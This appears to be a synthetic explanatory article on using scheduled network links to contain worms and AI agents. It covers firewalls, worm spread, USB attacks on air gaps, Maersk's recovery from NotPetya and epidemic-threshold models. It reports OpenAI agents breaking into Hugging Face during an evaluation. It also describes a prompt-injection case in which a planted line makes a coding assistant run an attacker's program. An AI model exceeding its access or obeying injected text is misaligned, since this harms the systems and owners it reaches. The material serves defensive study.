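# Containing the network reach of AI agents with scheduled or intermittent connectivity

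## Networks, malicious software and agents that use them

A scheduled link is a network connection that is open only at set times or during set phases of a job. Companies use these links around backup stores and industrial plants, and some developers now use them around AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser. The links are meant to slow the spread of malicious software between parts of a network and to limit what an agent can contact and change. Concern about what agents can contact and change grew in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a later report by the evaluation organisation METR.

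### Machines, links and segments

A network consists of machines and the links between them. A machine may be a laptop, a server in a data centre or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. Each machine has an address, and each program that accepts connections does so at a numbered port on that address (web servers typically use port 80). Data travel in packets, small blocks that carry the addresses of sender and recipient. Two machines have a link if packets can get from one to the other. Two servers may be cabled together in the same rack and still have no link in this sense, because the equipment between them drops every packet.

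Firewalls drop packets that their rules don't allow. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines them as devices or programs that control traffic between networks or machines with different security postures. The simplest kind compares each packet with a list of rules about addresses, ports and direction of travel. Most firewalls now also keep a table of open connections. When a machine inside the network starts a permitted connection to a machine outside, the firewall records the connection and lets through its later packets, including replies. So a rule that allows only inside machines to start connections still lets data in, because every download arrives as a reply.

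Most firewalls once stood at the outer edge of a network, but an attack from one inside machine on another often never crosses that edge. Network designers therefore began to place firewalls inside as well, for instance around the machines that handle accounts or personnel files. Each group of machines behind an inner firewall is called a segment and can reach the rest of the network only through controlled links. According to IEEE's *Computer worms*, this prevents an intruder on one machine from reaching arbitrary addresses elsewhere in the organisation.

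A proxy sits between a laptop and a web site. The laptop connects to the proxy, which makes a separate connection to the site, so the proxy can examine each request and log or refuse it. Scarfone and Hoffman note that examining everything takes time and that each type of traffic needs its own module in the proxy. Vendors supply generic modules for the types that have none, but these simply let the traffic tunnel through.

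Programmers also use a more specialised go-between called a package mirror. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in public registries, and most software builds on them. A mirror is a server that keeps local copies, so that machines in the organisation can install packages without contacting the registry.

Firewalls and proxies enforce a network policy, a set of rules that determines which destinations a machine or agent may contact. The policy can either block listed destinations and permit all others, or permit only listed destinations, in which case it is called an allowlist. Allowlists follow Scarfone and Hoffman's general advice to block all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy does not expressly permit.

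### How a worm spreads

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Worms first became widely known in 1988. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish a worm from a virus, which hides in an ordinary file, needs a user to act and so tends to spread more slowly, but they acknowledge that the line between the two is not sharp.

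Their taxonomy divides the spread into steps. A worm first has to find another machine. It may try addresses in order or at random, work from a list its author prepared, look up addresses stored on the machine it already runs on, or wait until another machine makes contact. Next it has to get a copy across, either by sending it directly or by hiding it in normal traffic. Then the copy has to start running. If the worm exploits a flaw in a service that is always on, the copy runs at once. Otherwise it may sit idle for days or weeks until a person opens it or logs in, or until a scheduled job such as an automatic updater starts it.

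Firewalls obstruct the first two steps only for traffic that passes through them. As Weaver and colleagues note, a worm that targets nearby addresses first needs only one breach in a firewall to search the whole local network behind it.

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It infected at least 75,000 machines in all, and the number infected at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, going from one machine to 75,000 would take about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had clogged parts of the network. Code Red, which infected over 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled only about every 37 minutes. At that rate,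 going from one machine to 359,000 would take between 11 and 12 hours.

Slammer spread too fast for people to contain. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. They argued that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. A link that is already closed when an outbreak starts is a crude automatic defence, since it does not depend on anyone noticing the outbreak.

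A worm can spread without searching for addresses. Shai-Hulud, the best-known worm of the past year or so, spreads through software packages on npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. Once it has run on a developer's machine, it publishes infected versions of other packages under that developer's name, and anyone who installs those packages may spread it further. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in September 2025 in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Two months later, New Zealand's cyber security centre, NCSC, passed on reports of an evolved version in almost 500 packages in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025).

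The pace has since picked up. In May 2026, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, a single hijacked account published 639 malicious package versions to npm within an hour. The registry then introduced a scanner that holds each new package for five to fifteen minutes before anyone can install it. In September, the unchanged malicious code got past the scanner in four packages.

A machine catches this kind of worm during a routine installation of software from a source it is supposed to trust, so a firewall that permits traffic to the registry does not block it. A package mirror helps if it holds only versions from before an outbreak. If it has copied an infected version, it will keep distributing that version after the registry has deleted the original, which is presumably why CISA urged organisations to search their own package stores for affected copies.

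### How an agent reaches a network

Definitions of an agent vary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model selects the actions, but it produces only text. An ordinary program, called the runtime, gives the model the task, descriptions of the available tools and any notes from earlier sessions. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The runtime executes the tool, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this cycle as continuing until the agent has met its goal, exhausted its budget or refused to continue. An incoming message or a timer can start the cycle with nobody present.

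The model therefore reaches the network only through its tools, whose packets look like any others to a firewall. Three kinds of tool matter most here.

The first is the shell, or command line. It can run any program on the machine, including programs that download files, install packages or log in to other machines. A list of tools shows the shell as a single entry, which badly understates what it can do. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent's tools and grouped them by the effects they can produce. Five of the ten effects were still available through the shell without any of the tools specifically named for them. The inventory covers only one agent and was made from the inside by a single author, but the reason for the result is general. A shell can start other programs, and those programs can do most of what a dedicated tool does.

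An agent with a browser can read web pages. It can also change things by submitting forms and pressing buttons on those pages.

The remaining route is through another agent or an outside service such as email, payments or cloud computing. The agent's machine contacts one destination, which then acts on others. A mail server, for example, can deliver messages to any number of machines that the agent's machine has no link to. An agent's reach is everything it can contact or change over a stated period, directly or through other systems. This can extend far beyond the addresses listed in its network policy.

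An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found, whereas a fixed program follows a set routine. A nightly backup job copies the same folders to the same server, and an operator can look up the server's name in the settings. Even a worm follows a search routine that its author wrote beforehand. In one of Dehghantanha's scenarios, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set up a local copy. The assistant opens a list on the web, selects a project, downloads it and runs its set-up program. The user did not specify the project or the sites that the set-up program would contact, and could not have known them in advance. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about skills, which are written instructions for a type of task that users can add to an agent. One skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

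A network operator cannot work out an agent's destinations by reading its code, because the code does not contain them. When a link is closed, a backup job reports an error and stops, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. The content it finds may also include instructions planted by an attacker, which security researchers call prompt injection. In the same scenario, an attacker adds a line addressed to AI assistants to the project's description, and the assistant downloads and runs the attacker's program.

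Operators often respond by running agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts the files, programs and network connections available to anything inside it. Security guidance in an agent's instructions is not a substitute because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, it works only through the model, so later text can override it. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives. A firewall outside the sandbox works the same way regardless of the model's input.

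It matters where the enforcement runs. When Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents, several of the protection mechanisms failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the controls on file access ran at the same level of privilege as the code that handled incoming text, with nothing separating the two. The software that connects developers to a sandbox can also be a weak spot. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a malicious release of the development kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs agents in isolated environments. The isolation held, but developers install the kit on their own machines, and the malicious code ran there during installation. Researchers caught it about 11 minutes after publication. At the kit's average of some 12,000 downloads a week, that is long enough for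 roughly 13 downloads.

### Four segments in a row

A scheduled link adds a timetable to the firewall between two segments. The firewall applies its usual policy during a window, the period in which the link is open, and drops all traffic at other times. Such a link can help contain a worm or an agent, but the two need different measures. For a worm, the measure is how many machines carry a copy after a given number of hours or days. For an agent, it is which systems the agent has been able to contact or change, because a single copy can do serious damage without multiplying.

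Consider a small software company that lets an agent write code. Its network has four segments, arranged in a row.

| Segment | What it holds | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The sandbox in which the agent writes and runs code | Package mirror |
| Package mirror | Copies of outside packages, and packages that the company builds itself | Workspace, test system |
| Test system | Machines that install new versions and check them | Package mirror, production system |
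| Production system | Machines that serve customers and store their data | Test system |

Three links join the neighbouring pairs of segments. Each link opens for only ten minutes a night, during which data can cross in both directions. Segments that are not neighbours have no link between them. Machines within one segment can reach each other at any hour.

In normal work, the agent fetches packages from the mirror and leaves finished code there. The test system collects the new version, and the production system takes versions that pass the tests. The mirror also gets fresh copies from the public registry by a separate route, which the example does not cover. The timetable sets how long each window lasts but not when it opens, so the three windows may coincide or fall at different times of the night, in any order.

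## Scheduled links compared with air gaps and ordinary segmentation

The software company's ten-minute links differ from an ordinary internal firewall only in that they run on a schedule. Several other arrangements also restrict traffic between segments, and people often use their names loosely, especially "air gap".

### What makes a link scheduled

Engineers who plan networks that include satellites and spacecraft have precise terms for intermittent links. *Delay-Tolerant Networking Architecture* (Cerf, 2007) describes a link by its capacity at each time t, C(t), in bits per second. When C(t) is zero, the two ends have no connection. The paper calls a period of positive capacity a contact. A contact's volume is its length multiplied by the capacity, which is the most data that can cross. If the link between the company's test system and its production system carries 1 gigabit per second,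 a ten-minute window has a volume of 600 gigabits, or 75 gigabytes.

In Cerf's terms, a contact is scheduled if the two ends have agreed beforehand when it will start and how long it will last, as when a ground station waits for a satellite to pass overhead. The agreement alone doesn't prevent traffic at other times, so a security measure also needs enforcement. A link between two segments counts as scheduled here only if an operator fixes the windows in advance and a device that neither segment controls drops every packet sent outside them.

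The operator can also tie a window to a phase of work instead of a set time. The link between the agent's workspace and the package mirror might open when a job reaches its installation step and close when that step ends. This resembles what Cerf calls an on-demand contact, such as a dial-up connection, which exists only after somebody starts it, except that the agent must not be able to start this one.

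A link's open fraction is the share of time it is open. The company's links are open for 10 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so their open fraction is about 0.7 percent.

### Air gaps and other neighbours

| Arrangement | When data can cross | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent segmentation | At any time, if the policy permits the traffic | A firewall around the machines that hold personnel files |
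| Scheduled link | Only during windows, if the policy permits the traffic | The company's nightly link to its production system |
| Air gap | When a person carries them across | Control computers in a plant that staff update from a USB drive |
| One-way link | At any time, in one direction | A power station that sends readings to head office |
| Rate limit | At any time, up to a set speed | A link capped at 7 megabits per second |
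| Random failure | At moments that nobody chose | A faulty cable |

The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for sensitive US government systems, defined an air gap in the April 2015 edition of its glossary. The definition requires that the two systems "are not connected physically" and that "any logical connection is not automated". Data can still cross, but "only manually, under human control". A scheduled link meets neither condition, because its cable stays in place when the link is closed and the machines exchange data during a window with nobody present.

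The wording about physical connections has caused some trouble, because two laptops on the same Wi-Fi network have no cable between them. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), an email discussion at an industry body for web certificates, includes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* already rules out wireless connections. The official definition arguably does too, since Wi-Fi traffic is automated. However, a machine with its wireless card switched off satisfies both parts of the definition, even though changing one setting could connect it. NIST's *Glossary*, which collects the Committee's definitions along with others, cautions readers against treating its entries as official or preferred.

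Companies that sell backup systems use the term "air gap" more broadly. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical, logical and cloud air gaps. A physical air gap disconnects the storage from every other system, which gives the most security but makes updating and restoring laborious. Logical and cloud air gaps are easier to keep up to date but, as IBM acknowledges, less robust. A backup store behind a firewall that opens for ten minutes a night is a scheduled link, even if its vendor sells it as a logical air gap. The difference matters to buyers because a misconfigured firewall can open a scheduled link at any hour, while a disconnected disk stays offline until someone connects it.

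Permanent segmentation applies the same policy at all hours. Adding a timetable doesn't help the firewall distinguish harmful from useful traffic. If the policy permits a harmful file at noon, it will also permit that file in the nightly window, so the timetable only delays the file.

One-way links are common in industry. According to Security Magazine, unidirectional gateways let operators send data from industrial control systems to other networks, including the public internet, while protecting the control systems from attack. The sender receives no acknowledgement, so, as Cerf notes, it may wrongly treat the data as undelivered. Ordinary downloads fail because the request and the reply must travel in opposite directions. A one-way link out of a power station keeps commands from getting in, but malicious software already inside can still use the link to send data out.

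A rate limit lowers C(t) but never brings it to zero. To carry the same 75 gigabytes a day as the company's window, a rate-limited link would need a constant speed of about 7 megabits per second. The two arrangements are nearly interchangeable for copying files nightly, but very different for stopping a worm. A one-megabyte malicious program can cross the rate-limited link at any hour in a little over a second. If it reaches the scheduled link at a random moment, it waits almost 12 hours on average for the next window, then crosses in less than a hundredth of a second.

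A link that fails at random can be open for the same fraction of the time as a scheduled one yet give far less protection. Suppose each connection attempt has a 1 in 144 chance of succeeding, independently of the others. A worm that tries once a second will get through after 144 attempts on average, which takes less than two and a half minutes. Faults that last for hours would delay the worm longer, but they would also delay useful traffic, and the operator wouldn't know when the link would come back.

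### The argument in six premises

The argument for scheduled links is that a worm or an agent can do little harm to a segment it can rarely contact. The full argument has six premises.

1. Nothing crosses by another route while the link is closed.
2. People or programs remove infections faster than the infections grow.
3. The windows are too short, or let through too little data, for the harm in question.
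4. The operator knows everything that a worm or agent can reach over the whole schedule.
5. Closing the link ends the agent's influence on the far side.
6. The gain in safety exceeds the cost.

An operator doesn't need all six premises for every purpose. Premise 2 concerns worms rather than single agents. Premise 5 matters mainly for agents, which can leave instructions or scheduled jobs behind on other machines. Premise 3 depends heavily on the type of harm, since copying a large database takes much longer than deleting it. Later sections test premises 2 to 6.

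Premise 1 comes before the rest because a timetable is of little use if the same data can go round it.

### Data that people carry

A USB drive is probably the most common way around a closed link. In Cerf's classification, plugging one in would be an opportunistic contact, meaning an unscheduled one. Data can move while the drive is connected, up to the drive's capacity. One 64-gigabyte drive a day can carry nearly as much as the company's ten-minute window. Oren Falkowitz, a former member of the US National Security Agency's Tailored Access Operations unit, told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that hackers who target isolated networks look for "regular, even if intermittent, access".

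The best evidence on how attackers get this access comes from the security company ESET (2021), which compared all the publicly known sets of malicious tools built for air-gapped networks. To be included, a set had to create a hidden offline channel between an isolated machine and the attacker. ESET counted 17 sets spanning 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. It combined published work from more than ten organisations with some analysis of its own. For three of the 17, it had only leaked documents and no sample of the software.

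All 17 used USB drives for that channel and targeted Windows. All were designed for espionage, although at least one could also carry out sabotage.

Most of the tools had what ESET calls a connected design. The attacker first infects a machine that has internet access. When someone plugs a USB drive into that machine, the malware adds a hidden copy of itself to the drive. When the drive later goes into a machine on the isolated network, the copy runs, collects files and saves them to the drive. When the drive returns to the connected machine, the malware there sends the files to the attacker. In the rarer offline design, the attack uses no machine with internet access, and ESET infers that a collaborator on site handles the drive.

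About half of the tools could only send data out. Their operators could not change the software's instructions once it was inside, so it carried out a fixed set of tasks, usually mapping the system and stealing files. The other tools could also receive commands by USB drive, but most accepted only a few simple ones. The air gap therefore took away much of the attackers' control even where it failed to keep them out. It would limit an AI agent on the isolated side less, since the agent can choose its next step without waiting for a command. That assumes the agent's model also runs on the isolated side, which would take far more computing power than typical spyware needs.

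University researchers have shown that data can also cross an air gap by sound, heat, light or radio emissions. ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used any of these methods. Mordechai Guri, who has developed many of them, told The Cipher Brief that people largely consider the subject theoretical and academic. ESET advises defenders to deal with USB drives first, which seems sensible.

The true number of tools is probably higher than 17, because security companies discover much new malware through reports from the machines that run their products, and isolated machines don't send such reports. Several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them. Tools that use a channel that leaves fewer traces than a USB drive are less likely to be counted.

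Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, crossed the air gap at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant on USB drives and damaged nearly 1,000 centrifuges, according to Vanlyssel (2024) in *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. Many people believe the United States and Israel built it. Vanlyssel thinks agents posing as contractors probably gave the drives to employees, but according to The Cipher Brief, it is unclear whether the person who brought the worm in did so knowingly. The plant's operators had relied on the air gap and had done little to separate the systems behind it. Vanlyssel argues that proper segmentation would have forced the worm to infect each system individually, giving the operators more time to detect it.

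The Cipher Brief recounts another case, from 2008, in which Russian intelligence allegedly put a worm on USB drives bound for shops near NATO's headquarters in Kabul. Someone then plugged one into a computer on an isolated network of US Central Command, which was overseeing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. How much harm resulted is uncertain. By contrast, air gaps limited a breach of Singapore's defence ministry, where intruders reached the unclassified networks but not the air-gapped ones that held more sensitive information.

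ESET attributes all 17 tools to advanced persistent threat groups, the security industry's term for skilled, well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long time. Air gaps therefore seem to stop most attackers. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, an ESET researcher, says air gapping provides extra protection but is "not a silver bullet".

For a scheduled link, premise 1 depends on people and buildings as much as on firewalls. In the software company, a developer who carries a new version from the workspace to a test machine on a USB drive at noon bypasses the schedule. So does a laptop that joins the workspace network in the morning and the test network in the afternoon. A closed link may encourage such workarounds, because staff who need a file now won't want to wait until night. The operator can disable USB ports or have staff check every drive at one controlled machine. Any remaining manual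 transfers are links with their own windows, which is why an air gap can itself work like a schedule.

### A backup store that opens only to receive copies

Scheduled links suit backup stores, which need contact with other machines only while they take copies. Backup stores also need protection from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so criminals can demand payment to unlock them. A victim with intact backups can restore the files without paying.

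Suppose the software company adds a backup store beside its production system. At two o'clock each night, the firewall between them opens the link, and the store requests every file that has changed since the previous night. It is safer for the store to start the connection because the production machines then need no password for the store. The files arrive as replies to the store's requests, so the firewall can refuse any connection that the production machines try to start.

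If the production system holds 2 terabytes and 3 percent of that changes in a day, the store has to fetch 60 gigabytes, which takes eight minutes at 1 gigabit per second. For each file, the store calculates a checksum, a short value derived from the contents, and compares it with the one the production system supplies. At ten past two, the firewall closes the link whether or not the copying has finished. The store saves the new copy without overwriting the older ones. Staff occasionally restore a copy to a separate machine to make sure it works.

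Ransomware often targets any backups it can reach. If the backup store connects to the network for only ten minutes each night, ransomware can't reach it for the rest of the day. A disk that staff unplug and lock away is safer still, but someone has to fetch it for every copy, and people sometimes forget to.

The schedule protects copies already in the store but doesn't check new ones. If ransomware encrypts the production files on Tuesday afternoon, the store will collect the encrypted files that night. The checksums will match, because they show only that each copy is identical to the file it was copied from.

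Whether a clean copy survives depends on how many copies the store keeps and how soon someone notices the damage. With seven nightly copies, the company has six days to notice, because by the seventh day after the attack the oldest copy is from the night of the attack and is already damaged. An intruder who stays hidden can outlast a much longer series of copies. Vanlyssel reports that the attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 had been inside the networks for months beforehand. After that long, every recent backup may contain the intruder's software, which can start running again when staff restore the files. Keeping some monthly copies for a year or more helps, as does restoring the data onto freshly installed machines without the old programs.

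### Maersk and the server that was offline

In 2017, a destructive worm called NotPetya struck companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. Adam Banks, who led Maersk's response, said the worm infected 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Computer Weekly. If the number of infected machines started at one and doubled at a steady rate, it doubled about every 26 seconds. Maersk took six to eight hours to shut down its network, so disconnecting after the alarm came far too late to save most machines.

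The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores the accounts and permissions on a Windows network. Servers called domain controllers each hold a copy of it and pass changes to one another. These copies protect a company when one server breaks down, but they offer little protection from a worm that can reach all of them. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of information security after the attack, said the worm had taken out both the primary and the backup systems, and that its designers had specifically meant it to destroy online backups.

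One of Maersk's domain controllers survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Accounts agree on the power cut but differ on where it happened. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* puts the server in Ghana and says it was the only one of about 150 to escape. Powell and Banks both put it in Lagos, Nigeria. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks adds that the power cut lasted 48 hours and that Maersk's corporate jet collected the hard drive and the local administrator. Lagos is more credible because Banks led the response and Powell held a senior post at the company soon afterwards.

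The accounts also differ on how much depended on this server. The Cipher Brief claims Maersk had no backups or other means of recovery. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* likewise reports that Maersk could recover only because of the copy in Lagos. Banks, however, says the worm spared the company's mainframes, Linux machines and storage network, so Maersk could recover from backups, although the index to them was on an infected server. He estimates that the drive from Lagos saved up to four weeks. Even with it, restoring Active Directory took nine days by Powell's count, and Banks says the business needed three months to get fully back online.

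It is therefore fair to say that a server that happened to be offline greatly shortened the recovery, but less certain that it saved the company. Powell concluded that only offline backups count and that they need routine testing.

Maersk's luck may also have been less unusual than it sounds. If, for illustration, each of 150 domain controllers is offline 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 percent. A company can ensure that one is always offline by disconnecting them in rotation, though the offline copy will be slightly out of date.

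A planned rotation has the disadvantage, compared with the power cut in Lagos, that it reconnects the server by default at the next window. In Lagos, the administrator removed the drive by hand, so it never rejoined the infected network. With a rotation, staff would have to notice the outbreak and cancel the next window before it opened. With one window a day, they would have about 12 hours on average to do so.

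## When part-time links stop an infection and when they only slow it

An operator who notices an outbreak can cancel the next connection window. Even if nobody notices, a schedule may help, because staff and antivirus programs keep cleaning machines while the link is closed and the infection can't cross it. Premise 2 is that this clean-up outpaces the infection over a full cycle of open and closed periods. Epidemiologists have a simple model of infection and recovery, which computer scientists have long applied to worms.

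### Infection, recovery and the threshold

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, each machine is either infected or susceptible, meaning healthy but open to infection. Time advances in steps, which can represent minutes or days. During each step, an infected machine infects each susceptible neighbour with probability β (beta) and recovers with probability δ (delta), for example through a virus scan, a manual repair or a reset to a clean copy. A recovered machine is susceptible again, as when staff delete a worm but leave the flaw that let it in.

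While infection is rare, a machine's chance of being infected after the next step is approximately (1 − δ) times its present chance, plus β times the sum of its neighbours' chances. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (Sanatkar, White and colleagues, 2015) applies this linear approximation to all machines at once by multiplying the list of chances by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA. A is the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every machine, with a 1 where two machines share a link and a 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the list unchanged.

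After many steps, the infection grows or shrinks by a constant factor per step. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, 1 − δ + βλ, where λ (lambda) is the largest eigenvalue of A. The infection dies out if the factor is below 1, which means β/δ < 1/λ. The value 1/λ is the epidemic threshold of a fixed network.

The number λ measures how easily a network's layout lets an infection spread. Prakash describes it in *Propagation and Immunization in Large Networks* as roughly a count of the paths between pairs of machines, with longer paths counting for less. Five machines in a chain have a λ of 1.73. If one machine is instead linked to each of the other four, forming a star, λ is 2, although both layouts have four links. If all five are linked to one another, λ is 4. Whenever every machine has the same number of neighbours, λ equals that number.

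Sanatkar and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three machines, one of them linked to the other two. This network has a λ of about 1.41, so an infection dies out if β/δ is below about 0.71. With δ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the ratio is 0.5, and the infection died out from every starting point they plotted. Raising β to 0.6 makes the ratio 3, and the infection settled at a level where the middle machine was infected 77 percent of the time and each of the outer two 70 percent.

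The threshold doesn't depend much on the details of SIS. According to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), λ captures the effect of the network's layout in every published model of virus spread, including those in which recovery brings immunity, and only a constant changes from model to model.

### What a repeating schedule does to the threshold

When links open and close, A changes from step to step. Prakash, Tong and colleagues (2010), in *Virus Propagation on Time-Varying Networks*, took up the case of a network with different connections by day and by night. Suppose the schedule repeats every n steps, with adjacency matrices A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. The matrix for a full cycle is the product of the matrices for the single steps:

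S = [(1 − δ)I + βAₙ] × … × [(1 − δ)I + βA₂] × [(1 − δ)I + βA₁]

Multiplying the current level of infection by S gives the level one cycle later. If the largest eigenvalue of S is below 1, the infection eventually shrinks with each cycle and dies out.

The smallest useful example has two machines and one link, with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. In an open step, the infection is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2. In a closed step, machines can only recover, so the infection is multiplied by 0.9.

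| Link open | Factor per cycle | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.2 | Doubles in about 4 steps |
| One step in two | 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 | Doubles in about 18 steps |
| One step in three | 1.2 × 0.9² ≈ 0.97 | Halves in about 73 steps |
| One step in four | 1.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.87 | Halves in about 21 steps |

The break-even point is the open fraction f at which 1.2^f × 0.9^(1 − f) = 1, which is about 37 percent. A link open a quarter of the time therefore stops this infection, while one open half the time slows it a good deal but doesn't stop it.

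Doubling means little with only two machines, since both are soon infected. But the same factors apply to 1,000 machines with ten neighbours each if β is 0.03 and all the links open and close together.

If time runs continuously instead of in steps, the break-even point simplifies to δ/(βλ), where β and δ are now rates. In the two-machine example it is one third. If every link in the network is open 0.7 percent of the time, as on the software company's nightly schedule, and staff clean an infected machine after a day on average, the infection dies out only if an infected machine infects fewer than one other for every ten minutes of open time. That would stop an infection that waits for a person to open a file, but not Slammer, whose numbers doubled in seconds.

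When δ = 0, no infection is removed, so no schedule produces extinction. A closed step has a factor of exactly 1, so the infection stays the same size until the link opens, then resumes growing. In the two-machine example, the healthy machine has a 30 percent chance of infection in each open step, so infection takes 3.3 open steps on average. If one step in 100 is open, that is about 330 steps in total, compared with about three if the link is always open.

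### Schedules that nobody can rely on

The product condition holds only if the schedule repeats. Sanatkar and colleagues also studied networks that can switch among a set of layouts in any order. They used the joint spectral radius, which is the highest long-run growth factor per step that any order can produce. If it is below 1, the infection dies out whatever the order. For links that carry infection equally in both directions, the joint spectral radius equals the largest eigenvalue of the worst single step, so each layout must be below the threshold on its own.

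This test is much stricter. The two machines fail it even though opening the link one step in four ends the infection, because "any order" includes leaving the link open all the time, and an open step has a factor of 1.2. An operator can use the product condition if the firewall is certain to keep to the timetable. If an intruder could reprogram the firewall, or if staff often extend a window to finish a job, only the stricter condition gives a guarantee.

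An earlier study of malware on mobile devices claimed that the product condition was enough for any order. Sanatkar and colleagues disagree, and the proof supports them. In their simulations of 1,000 machines, the network switched at random among four layouts, and infections died out in every run that met the strict condition. The strict condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they acknowledge that it may predict an outbreak when the infection would die out.

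*A Parrondo paradox in susceptible-infectious-susceptible dynamics over periodic temporal networks* (Sejunti, Taylor and Masuda, 2024) models two groups that always have some contact with each other. Most contact takes place inside the first group on the five weekdays and inside the second at the weekend. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the weekday pattern used permanently sustains an infection once the infection rate exceeds 0.0272, and the weekend pattern does so above 0.0303. Alternating the two raises the threshold to 0.0335. At an infection rate of 0.032, either pattern alone would keep the infection going, but switching between them ends it, because each group's busy period ends before the infection has built up in the other group.

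An operator can sometimes ignore the order of events and work with the average network, in which a link that is open a tenth of the time counts as a tenth of a link. *Toward epidemic thresholds on temporal networks* (2019), a review, reports that in continuous time the average network gives the correct threshold if the layouts commute in a certain sense, which roughly means that their order makes no difference. They do when all links open and close together, as in the two-machine example. When different links open at different times, the layouts usually don't commute. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021), a survey, describes work in which non-commuting layouts lower the threshold and so help the infection.

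In the weekly example, averaging the two patterns over seven days gives a threshold of about 0.0343, above the true 0.0335. An operator who relied on averages would overestimate the protection, though here by only about 2 percent.

### What the model leaves out

The SIS model treats the states of neighbouring machines as independent and, in its linear form, ignores that a machine already infected can't be infected again. Both simplifications overestimate the risk of infection. Sejunti and colleagues note that the linear version gives an upper bound on the chance that an infection is still present at a given time, so if it predicts extinction, the infection will also die out in the full random model.

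An infection above the threshold can still die out early by chance, and on some networks it never gets far. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié studied worms in a model where each infected machine is later patched or disconnected and can't be infected again. Here β is the chance that an infected machine infects a given neighbour before its removal. If βλ is below 1, an outbreak that starts from one machine reaches at most √n/(1 − βλ) of the n machines on average. For 10,000 machines and βλ = 0.5, that is at most 200. They also show that an outbreak on a ring of machines stays small for any β below 1, even though a ring has a λ of 2 and βλ therefore exceeds 1 whenever β is above 0.5. The outbreak stays small because the worm can spread in only two directions and eventually fails to infect the next machine in each.

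The model's assumption about recovery is more troubling, because it keeps δ the same whether links are open or closed. A computer stays infected until something cleans it, and the cleaning tools often arrive over the network. If the two machines can recover only while their link is open, the infection is multiplied by 1 instead of 0.9 in each closed step and by 1.2 in each open step, so it grows under every schedule. Premise 2 therefore requires a way to clean machines while their link is closed.

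Recovery may also slow down in a large outbreak because staff can repair only so many machines a day. Operators rarely know β or δ. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (Wong and Tai, 2026) simulates malware under several levels of protection, using chosen rather than measured values. A poorly protected network had β = 0.15 and a recovery probability of 0.03, a ratio of 5, and about 95 percent of its machines ended up infected. Antivirus software brought the ratio down to about 0.4, yet 20 to 30 percent of machines were still infected at any time. The simulated networks have a few machines with very many links, which makes λ large and the threshold low. The simulation is useful for comparing defences, but a company can't use it to find out which side of the threshold its own network is on.

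### An infection that one segment can sustain

In the two-machine example, closing the link stops all spread. The software company's timetable limits spread much less, because it covers only the links between segments, not those within them.

Suppose the workspace contains ten machines, each linked to the other nine, so its λ is 9. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.03, an infection there grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.27 = 1.17 per step. Closing the link to the package mirror does not change this rate, and opening it can only add to the spread. An open link increases some entries of the matrix S and reduces none, and increasing entries in a matrix without negative numbers never lowers its largest eigenvalue. So if one segment is above its own threshold, no timetable for the links between segments can bring the whole network below its threshold.

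*Effect of Coupling on the Epidemic Threshold in Interconnected Complex Networks* (Sahneh, Scoglio and Chowdhury, 2012) showed that connecting two networks always raises the probability of infection. It also proved that if the combined network is connected, the long-run probability of infection is either zero for every machine or above zero for every machine.

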